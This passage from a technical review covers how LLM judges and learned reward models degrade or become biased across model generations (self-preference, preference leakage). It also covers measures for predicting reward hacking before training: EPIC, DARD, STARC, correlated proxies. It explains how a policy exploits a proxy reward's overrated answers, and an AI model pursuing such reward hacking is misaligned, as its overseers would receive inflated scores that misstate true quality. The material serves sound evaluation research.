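Singh and colleagues define four measures, each the difference between two of these accuracies:

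- Future-proofing is the old judge's accuracy on strong answers minus its accuracy on weak ones, here −3.2 points.
- Refresh advantage is how much better a judge trained on strong answers does on strong answers than the old judge, here +4.4.
- Backward compatibility is how much better the new judge does on weak answers than the old judge, here −2.3.
- Compatibility shift is the new judge's accuracy on weak answers minus its accuracy on strong ones, here −3.4.

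The next table averages each measure over the judges. There were three judges for DeepScaleR and two for MMLU-Pro, which left out Llama.

| Questions | Recipe | Future-proofing | Refresh advantage | Backward compatibility | Compatibility shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | Supervised | −3.0 | +1.1 | −2.3 | −0.4 |
| DeepScaleR | DPO | −3.4 | +5.2 | −0.4 | −2.2 |
| DeepScaleR | Combined | −4.3 | +5.8 | −0.6 | −2.1 |
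| MMLU-Pro | Supervised | −0.9 | +1.6 | +0.3 | −0.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | DPO | −0.9 | +2.6 | +0.6 | −1.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | Combined | −1.0 | +3.8 | +1.3 | −1.5 |

All 15 combinations of judge, recipe and question set had negative future-proofing and a positive refresh advantage. (The refresh advantage for Mistral-24B with DPO is 7.6 points in the paper's text but 4.4 in its table of scores.) Each test used 2,500 pairs of answers, so the standard error of each accuracy is about 1 point. The individual MMLU-Pro differences are therefore close to noise, although their direction is consistent.

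### Harder answers or unfamiliar ones?

Strong models' answers may be harder to judge, probably because their mistakes are subtler, so negative future-proofing doesn't show that a judge is out of date. Judges with no special training also did worse on the strong answers, though they had no reason to be more familiar with either group of answers. On DeepScaleR they lost 3.5 points on average, about the same as the 3.4 points lost by DPO judges trained on weak answers.

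The refresh advantage avoids this problem because it compares two judges on the same strong answers. It was 5.2 points with DPO on DeepScaleR, so training on the old data did lower accuracy. With supervised training it was only 1.1 points, less than the 3.0-point fall in accuracy, which suggests most of that fall came from difficulty.

But the refresh advantage may still overstate the effect of unfamiliarity. Strong answers could be better training data for judging any model, and there is some evidence for this. DPO judges trained on strong DeepScaleR answers did almost as well on weak answers as judges trained on weak ones. If familiarity is worth the same amount in both directions and the two effects add up, we can separate them:

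familiarity = (refresh advantage − backward compatibility) / 2 = (5.2 + 0.4) / 2 = 2.8

better data = (refresh advantage + backward compatibility) / 2 = (5.2 − 0.4) / 2 = 2.4

Roughly half of the benefit of retraining may come from matching the judge to the new models, and the other half from data that would have improved it anyway.

A judge trained on an earlier generation of models can also be much better than an untrained one. Training on weak answers raised Mistral-24B's score on strong answers from 38.0% to 65.4%, which is 86% of the improvement from training on strong answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share was less than half.

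These results all measure how well the judges assess outputs. Singh and colleagues did not train language models against the judges, and Raychev and colleagues' writing experiments showed that a more accurate judge can train a worse writer.

### Continued training and new questions

Developers could also update an old judge instead of training a new one. Singh and colleagues took the DPO judges trained for three passes on weak DeepScaleR answers and trained them for one more pass on strong answers.

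| Judge | Old judge on strong answers | After one more pass | New judge trained on strong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.9% | 37.2% | 40.9% |
| Ministral-8B | 54.9% | 54.8% | 59.2% |
| Mistral-24B | 65.4% | 66.1% | 69.7% |

The paper describes a new judge's remaining advantage as close to zero for the two Mistral-family judges, but the gaps in these scores are 3.7 to 4.3 points. The extra pass helped all three judges by 2.5 to 3.3 points on training-set questions paired with new answers, but for two of them most of that benefit disappeared on new questions. The comparison is somewhat unfair to continued training, because the new judges had three passes through the strong answers.

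New questions often reduced accuracy more than new models did. The researchers compared accuracy on training questions and unfamiliar ones, using new answers from the same models for both. Mistral-24B, trained on strong answers with the combined recipe, scored 81.3% on the training questions and 71.1% on the unfamiliar ones. Untrained judges did about equally well on both sets, so the unfamiliar questions weren't noticeably harder. The trained judges may have learned the correct answers to some of the training questions, which would help them judge any model's responses to those questions but not responses to new ones. Judges given supervised training usually had smaller drops but were also less accurate overall.

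### When developers replace the judge

Retraining on newer answers produces a different judge, and developers also switch to newer or larger judges for other reasons. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) audits two sequences of judge replacements on four sets of judging tasks. One sequence used increasingly large Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The other used four successive MiniMax releases, from M2 to M2.7.

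Only the step from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-4B reliably improved accuracy, and only on two of the four sets. One was LLMBar, which contains deliberately misleading pairs, where accuracy rose from 46.3% to 61.7%. The other was a sample of human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. On the remaining two sets, the largest Qwen3 judge was slightly less accurate than the smallest. No MiniMax release was reliably better than the one before it, and the largest difference was 2.2 points. Better judges were less affected by the order of the answers, but MiniMax-M2.7 still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers were swapped.

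Two judges with equal accuracy aren't necessarily interchangeable. If each is right on 80 of 100 pairs, they could still disagree on as many as 40. A developer who assessed last year's model with one judge and this year's with the other couldn't tell how much of the difference in results came from the models rather than the judges.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) measured this directly by having old and new versions of three judges score the same machine-learning research proposals, then comparing which proposals each version placed in its top 30%. Some of these selections change even when the same version scores the proposals twice, so the last column gives the additional change due to the new version.

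| Replacement | Change in average score, in standard deviations | Top 30% that changed | Beyond rerunning the same judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter, possibly zero | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 14 points |

A change in leniency is the easiest to correct. The developer can have both versions score a set of reference items, called anchors, and estimate the offset between their scores. This worked reasonably well for Qwen's average score, though not for individual proposals.

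A formula for converting the old judge's scores into the new judge's can't correct for a change in ranking. If the old judge gave two proposals a 7 and the new one gives them a 6 and an 8, no formula can turn 7 into both. As a judge, Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so the differences largely cancelled out in the average score. Although its scores weren't comparable with Gemma 3's, Gemma 4 was much better at separating sound proposals from flawed ones.

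Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each one, and the number of defects it listed helped distinguish good proposals from bad ones. Rewording the prompt partly restored the spread of scores, and the problem didn't appear on code reviews. Someone who checked the judge only on code, or only read its comments, would have missed the problem.

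Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 judge calls before developers replace a judge. If most scores are identical, developers should not use the new judge. If the ranking has changed by more than a rerun would explain, they should score the old items again. If only the average has moved, they can recalibrate. Zhang and Yang set the thresholds after seeing some of their results, but the rule also gave a sensible diagnosis for two later replacements of commercial models.

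*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) found that all five changes of model version shifted the average grade LLM judges gave to essays. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered it by 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. Without correction, this would look like a sudden decline in students' writing. Calibrating each version on 100 human-graded essays removed almost all of this false decline. But across the judges, the typical error for a single essay fell only from 191 to about 160 points, because the judges also disagreed with people about which essays were better.

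### Changing what evidence the judge receives

Some judges need another program to gather evidence, and replacing that program can also affect their accuracy. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained reward models to predict which of two websites people would prefer. An agent first uses each website, and the reward model receives a recording of what happened.

The agent can click on things at random, plan all its actions at the start, or look at the screen after every action before choosing the next. In an exploratory test, the researchers trained a separate reward model on recordings of each kind and tried each model on all three. These reward models did not receive the websites' code.

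| Recordings used in training | Tested on random actions | Tested on planned actions | Tested on step-by-step actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.95% | 68.05% | 68.85% |
| Planned at the start | 67.72% | 69.03% | 68.67% |
| Step by step | 67.29% | 68.39% | 70.07% |

The reward model trained on step-by-step recordings lost 2.8 points when it received random ones. A reward model trained on random recordings scored only 67.95% on them, so 2.1 points of the loss came from less informative evidence and only about 0.7 from the mismatch with training. The reward model trained on random recordings improved when it received step-by-step ones, but stayed 1.2 points below the model trained on them. Each row has only one reward model, so the smaller differences could easily be chance.

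A second test on games used 5 to 10 training runs for each size of reward model. Accuracy was 2.7 to 3.1 points lower on recordings of a weaker agent, Qwen3.5-27B, than on recordings of GPT 5.4 Mini. The researchers did not train reward models on the weaker agent's recordings, so this drop can't be divided in the same way.

### Self-preference

A judge may also rate responses more highly because it or a related model wrote them. Researchers call a judge's bias towards its own responses self-preference. Both biases are hard to measure because a good model's responses deserve high ratings. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) addresses this by comparing the judge's scores for its own responses with separate reference judgements of their quality.

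*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared how different judges rated the same models. It used four families of open models, and no judge assessed its own responses. A judge from the Qwen family gave Qwen responses 62.0% of the available wins and the other families' responses an average of 46.0%. That 16-point gap overstates the judge's bias because Qwen's responses were the best in the test. Judges from the other families gave them 54.4%, so the Qwen judge's extra support was only 7.6 points.

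| Family | Wins from its own family's judge | Wins from the other judges | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

Judges also gave each token in responses from their own model family about twice the probability, on average, that they gave tokens in other families' text. Accounting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. This is consistent with judges favouring familiar text, but it doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference.

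Hiding the models' names is unlikely to stop judges from favoring their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every medical judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and seeing the names made little difference. Self-preference is common but not universal. *Play Favorites* (2025) controlled for quality and found almost none in two older Claude models, while Llama 3 8B rated its own responses too low. *UDA* (2025) also found large differences between judges, some of which rated their own answers higher than other judges did and some lower.

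### Preference leakage through training data

A judge can favour a model from another family if that model was trained on outputs from the judge's family. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate student model on each set of answers, then used the same three models to judge the students against one another.

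Their leakage score measures how much more often a student wins when its own teacher is the judge. For each student in a pair, it is

(win rate from its own teacher − average of the two teachers' win rates) / that average

and the final score averages the results for both students. Suppose GPT-4o prefers its own student in 60% of comparisons, while Gemini prefers GPT-4o's student in only 40%. The average is 50%, so the score is 10/50, or 20%. Without ties, the other student gives the same result.

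The score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6% with Mistral-7B students and 27.9% with Qwen-2.5-14B students. For Llama and Gemini, it was 16.4% and 21.9%, but for GPT-4o and Llama it was only −0.1% and 1.7%. All the large effects involved Gemini, so the result doesn't show that every teacher favours its own student.

Li and colleagues then varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data, using GPT-4o, Gemini and Mistral students.

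| Relation between judge and data writer | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Data writer trained on the judge's answers, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Data writer trained on the judge's answers, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

Passing the data through an intermediate model barely reduced the bias. Developers often train new models partly on the output of older ones, so this bias could lead a judge to favour a new model even if the judge and the new model have different names and developers.

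The judges were poor at recognising their own students' responses, so recognition probably doesn't explain their bias towards them. But a small classifier could tell the three students apart 82.4% of the time. In a later test, rewriting the responses to remove their distinctive style reduced the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges seem to respond to style and formatting that students learn from their teachers.

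### Why a relative can be a good trainer but a biased judge

Malik and colleagues found that reward models from a policy's own lineage trained better policies. Their finding need not contradict these results, because training and assessment compare different things, and their policies improved on separate benchmarks as well as in scores from a related reward model.

Suppose a judge gives 0.3 extra points to anything written in its family's style. If a training algorithm compares eight responses from one learner, all in that style, subtracting the group's average removes the bonus. If the judge instead compares the learner with an unrelated model, only the learner gets the bonus, which can decide a close comparison. A bias could therefore do little harm in training and still distort an assessment, though this doesn't explain why the related reward models trained better policies.

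The bonus cancels out only if all of the learner's responses share the style equally. If they vary, training rewards the responses most like those of the judge's family, and the learner may drift toward that style. Li and colleagues found signs of this in students trained through DPO using only the teachers' preferences between existing responses. The leakage score was 5.2%, much lower than the 23.6% for students that imitated the teachers' answers, but a judge may still overrate a model it helped to train.

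## Measures that predict whether a reward function will train a new learner

Developers can run the training to find out whether an old reward model or judge will train a new learner, but for a large language model this is slow and expensive, and the result can mislead them. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, point out that a good reward can fail because the algorithm did not optimise it properly, and a bad one can pass by luck. Suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The learner goes to A and passes the test. If A later becomes unreachable, the learner goes to C, the worst option. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) adds that nobody knows how much such results depend on the choice of algorithm, network and computing budget.

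Researchers have therefore looked for measures that need no training run. Most compare the learned reward with the true one on a sample of behaviour, so the result depends heavily on which behaviour the sample includes.

### The EPIC distance

Gleave and colleagues' measure, EPIC, gives the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. Multiplying a reward by 10 or adding the shaping terms from the AIRL section changes its values but not the best policy, so simply subtracting one reward from the other would not work. EPIC removes these differences in two steps.

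The first step removes the shaping. For a move from state s to state s′ by action a, it replaces the reward r(s, a, s′) with

r(s, a, s′) + average of [γ r(s′, A, S′) − r(s, A, S′) − γ r(S, A, S′)]

where S and S′ are randomly drawn states and A is a randomly drawn action. Suppose there are two states, start and goal, and the true reward is always 0. Someone adds shaping with Φ = 10 at the goal and 0 at the start, and γ is 0.9. Moving from start to goal now earns 9. If both states are equally likely in the random draws, the formula gives 9 − 4.95 − 4.5 + 0.45 = 0, which is the original reward.

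The second step samples moves from a "coverage distribution" that the researcher chooses, and computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards. The distance is

√((1 − ρ) / 2)

This is 0 for a perfect correlation, 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for a perfect negative one.

EPIC comes with a guarantee about regret, which is the true reward lost by following the learned reward's best policy instead of the true reward's best policy. The regret is at most

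16 · K · (size of the true reward) · distance / (1 − γ)

K depends on coverage. For every move, K times the move's probability in the coverage distribution must be at least the probability that either best policy makes that move at any given time. If the learned reward's best policy makes a move 40% of the time and that move makes up 1% of the sample, K is at least 40. If the move never appears in the sample, no K is large enough and the guarantee no longer holds.

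The guarantee also holds in changed environments, as long as the sample covers what the best policies do there. But it is so loose that it rarely gives a useful number. With K = 40 and γ = 0.99, it multiplies the distance by 64,000 times the size of the reward.

### A maze where the first learner succeeded and new ones failed

The measured distances were more informative than the bound. Gleave and colleagues learned several rewards in a simulated maze, computed their EPIC distances from the true reward, and then trained new policies on the learned rewards. They computed the distances using three coverage distributions: random actions, an expert's behaviour, and a mixture of the two. Returns closer to zero are better.

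| Reward | Distance (random) | Distance (expert) | Distance (mixture) | First learner's return | New learner's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | – | −5.2 |
| Fitted to true reward values | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | – | −5.5 |
| Fitted to preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | – | −5.6 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −5.4 | −27.3 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −5.1 | −30.7 |
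| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | – | −30.4 |

In the AIRL rows, the policies trained alongside the rewards did about as well as one trained on the true reward, but new policies trained on those rewards in the same maze failed. EPIC gave both rewards a large distance under every coverage distribution, so a developer who had looked only at the first learner could have used it to detect the problem. The state-only result is also a reason for caution about AIRL, because Fu and colleagues' state-only reward had successfully trained new policies in a version of this maze.

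Gleave and colleagues designed the Mirage reward to defeat the measure. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does. Random actions rarely lead there and the expert almost never goes there, so Mirage scores better on both samples than the learned rewards that trained good policies. Mixing expert and random actions reveals the flaw, because the expert's actions get the policy round the wall and the random ones make it wander. This worked because the researchers knew roughly where the problem was, but for a new learner, nobody knows in advance which unusual behaviour to include.

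### Later distances

The first step of EPIC pairs states at random, so it evaluates the reward function on impossible moves, such as a household robot teleporting across a room. A learned reward function has not been trained on such moves, so its output for them is arbitrary. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) introduces DARD, a distance that avoids most of these moves by using a model of the environment to predict which states can follow.

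In a simulated robot-arm task, two learned rewards produced policies with returns of 82.3 and 32.8. With random-action coverage, EPIC put the better reward slightly further from the true reward than the worse one (0.182 against 0.165), while DARD ranked them correctly (0.050 against 0.064). DARD assumes the environment will stay the same, so it suits a developer who is changing only the learner. It works poorly where neighbouring moves earn almost identical rewards, because noise in the learned reward then dominates the comparison.

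Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, object to EPIC's guarantee because it scales with the size of the reward numbers, which can be huge even if the best and worst policies earn nearly the same. Their family of distances bounds the loss as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. The bound covers any change of policy that improves the score under the learned reward, so it holds even if the learner doesn't reach the optimum. There is also a lower bound, so a large distance guarantees that some such change would do serious harm. In one version, as *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) explains, a distance of 0 means that two rewards rank policies almost identically, and 1 means that they rank them in almost opposite orders. Nearly all pairs of rewards have a distance close to 0.5.

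Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, a STARC distance correlated with regret at 0.86, compared with 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD. In larger environments, the distances have to be estimated, and the estimates can be poor. In a robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped version of it, although the correct distance is 0. The estimates still ranked four altered rewards correctly.

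A small STARC distance is reassuring for any learner, because the bound holds whatever policy the learner ends up with. A reward with a large distance may still work for a particular learner, since that learner may never make the harmful change.

These distances also ignore shaping by design, though shaping can determine how fast a learner improves. In a task where an agent had to dodge bouncing balls, Wulfe and colleagues' policies averaged 9.6 when trained on the true reward and 12.0 when trained on a shaped version. The EPIC and DARD distances between those two rewards are both 0. A particular learner can therefore still struggle to optimise a reward at distance 0 from the true one, just as it can learn slowly from an accurate reward model with low reward variance.

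### Why a low average error can hide a large loss

Computing any of these distances requires the true reward. With language models, developers usually have only a test set of human judgements, and they check how often the reward model agrees with it.

Suppose a model can give three answers to a question, A, B and C. Their true rewards are 1, 0 and 0, but a learned proxy reward gives them 1, 0 and 2. The old policy answers A 50% of the time, B 49% and C 1%. On the old policy's answers, the proxy is wrong by only 0.02 on average. If we draw pairs of these answers and ignore ties in true reward, the proxy scores the better one higher 98% of the time. Yet a policy that maximises the proxy always answers C and gets a true reward of 0.

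Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that, for any nonzero limit on average error, however small, there are realistic data distributions on which a learned reward function can stay within the limit and still lead to a policy with high regret. They also show that similar failures can occur when training penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point, as RLHF does.

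They also prove a positive result. For a given data distribution that covers everything, a sufficiently small error does guarantee low regret. A one-step version is easy to derive. The proxy can prefer a worse answer to the best one only if its errors on those two answers add up to at least the difference in their true rewards. This gives

regret ≤ average error / probability of the rarest answer

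In the example, the bound is 0.02 / 0.01 = 2, which is useless because the regret can't exceed 1. To guarantee a regret of at most 0.1, the average error would have to be 0.001 or less. If the data contained all three answers equally often, an error of 0.033 would be enough. A language model can write so many responses, most of them with tiny probabilities, that no realistic test error could be low enough for such a guarantee.

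### Correlation under a reference policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a good proxy relative to a chosen base policy. A proxy is r-correlated if its scores have a correlation of r > 0 with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

They also prove how much improvement a developer can count on:

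true improvement ≥ (1/r) · [proxy improvement − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

Both improvements are measured in standard deviations under the base policy. The last term, the chi-squared divergence χ², is the average, under the new policy, of (new probability / old probability), minus 1. The next table applies the formula to the three answers.

| | Old policy | After a small change | After a large change |
|---|---|---|---|
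| Shares of A, B and C | 50%, 49%, 1% | 60%, 39%, 1% | 30%, 30%, 40% |
| Correlation of proxy and true reward | 0.92 | 0.92 | −0.08 |
| Average proxy reward | 0.52 | 0.62 | 1.10 |
| Average true reward | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| χ² from the old policy | 0 | 0.04 | 15.4 |
| Guaranteed change in true reward | – | at least +0.06 | no worse than −0.20 |

The small change keeps C rare, and the formula guarantees an improvement. The large change makes C 40 times as common. The proxy reward doubles, the correlation disappears, and the true reward falls by 0.20, almost exactly the worst case the formula allows.

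Laidlaw and colleagues recommend penalising χ² divergence during training instead of the usual KL divergence. Both are averages over the policy's answers, and an answer that has become 40 times as likely counts as log 40, or 3.7, in KL and as 40 in χ². In their language-model test, where a larger reward model supplied the true reward, the median true reward was 16.94 with the χ² penalty and 16.81 with the KL penalty, a difference within the variation between runs. Both beat the base policy's 16.37, and training with no penalty scored 9.16.

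For agents that act over many steps, what the penalty compared mattered more. In a glucose-control task, giving slightly less insulin each time looks like a small change in actions but eventually takes the patient far outside the healthy range. Penalising changes in the states and actions the policy reached improved on the base policy, but penalising changes in its choice of actions did not.

A high correlation therefore depends on both the reward and the base policy. If a developer measured 0.92 on last year's model, that figure is weak evidence about a new model that starts out answering C 40% of the time. The formula is useful again if the developer treats the new model as the base policy and measures the correlation on that model's responses, which requires some new human judgements but no training.

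### How well accuracy predicts trained language models

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) measured how well a reward model's test accuracy predicts the result of training. They made ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct by randomly reversing different shares of the preference labels. Each model served as the true reward for the other nine, giving 90 pairs. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the true reward achieved by optimizing against it was 0.75 for best-of-N selection and 0.61 for PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy could still produce quite different policies.

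Using responses from the model being trained improved the test's correlation only slightly for PPO, from 0.61 to 0.65, and lowered it for best-of-N, from 0.75 to 0.64. The quality of the responses mattered more. For PPO, the most informative test pairs matched a very good response with a middling one, while for best-of-N they matched a middling response with a poor one. This makes sense because PPO moves the policy further, so the policy ends up choosing among better responses. Rewording the test prompts also weakened the prediction for PPO.

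These figures probably overstate how well accuracy predicts whether a reward model can be reused. All ten reward models and the policy came from the same Llama model, so the lineage penalty that Malik and colleagues found did not arise in this experiment. Random label errors are also milder than a consistent bias that a policy can exploit.

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested more varied reward models and used real people as judges. They used each of nine popular reward models to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO, then put the trained models on Chatbot Arena, where users cast 12,190 votes. Only five of the nine scored above the original. The model trained with the largest reward model, which has 340 billion parameters, scored lowest, but its score was too close to the original's to count as a real decline.

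Accuracy on a large set of human comparisons best predicted the Arena scores, with a reported correlation of 0.77. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the Arena scores. However, with only nine reward models, the 95% interval around 0.77 runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared many measures on the same nine outcomes, which tends to make the best one look better than it is.

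A reward model's weakest categories predicted the outcome better than its average did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025), a review, argues from this kind of result that leaderboards should be designed to look for shortcomings. This advice is also sensible for reuse, since a new learner may go straight to an area that the old one seldom visited. But Frick and colleagues trained only one language model with one algorithm, and they warn that their results may not apply to others.

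### Ranking policies instead of responses

A newer method needs neither the true reward nor reinforcement learning on the reward being tested. Wang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, start from pairs of recordings in which one is better than the other:

1. They use the better recordings to estimate how valuable each action is to an expert.
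2. They train a policy to imitate the worse recordings.
3. They shift this policy towards the expert in small steps and save versions along the way. In theory, each version is better than the last.
4. The candidate reward scores every version, and the result is the rank correlation between its ranking and the known order.

On HalfCheetah, the true reward and a shaped version of it both scored 0.99. Adding a small bonus for an irrelevant goal lowered the score to 0.75, a large bonus lowered it to 0.52, and a random reward scored −0.93. An earlier method that only checks pairs of recordings gave a perfect score to the true reward, the shaped version, and both versions with a bonus.

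The researchers assumed these rewards were in descending order of quality and did not train policies on them, so it isn't known how well the scores predict training. Every saved policy also lies between the bad recordings and the expert. A reward like Mirage would probably score very well, because none of those policies would visit the spot where it is wrong. Wang, Ou and colleagues acknowledge that a high score validates a reward only for situations the recordings cover.

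### What a small training run adds

A short training run produces the behaviour missing from these measures, because training pushes the learner towards whatever the reward overrates. In the three-answer example, there is a 37% chance that 100 responses from the old policy include no C. After training has raised C to 40%, the chance that ten responses include no C is below 1%. A developer who can collect only a few human judgements will learn more by collecting them on the trained policy's responses.

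Best-of-N selection can find overrated responses without training the new learner. The developer samples many responses from the new learner and has people check the ones with the highest scores. In the example, the highest-scoring of 100 responses is C 63% of the time. Frick and colleagues include a similar test with up to 32 responses per prompt, and on coding problems many reward models selected worse responses as the number of responses grew. But selection can't fully replace training, since Malik and colleagues' Llama-based reward models selected responses well but trained the policy poorly.

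A trial run can also be too short. Raychev and colleagues' largest writer got worse only after about 130 steps, so its judge would have passed a 100-step trial. It would be safer to save several checkpoints, have people rate a sample of responses from each, and track how well their ratings correlate with the reward model's scores. If the correlation is falling while the scores rise, the developer has reason to expect trouble in a longer run, even if quality is still improving.
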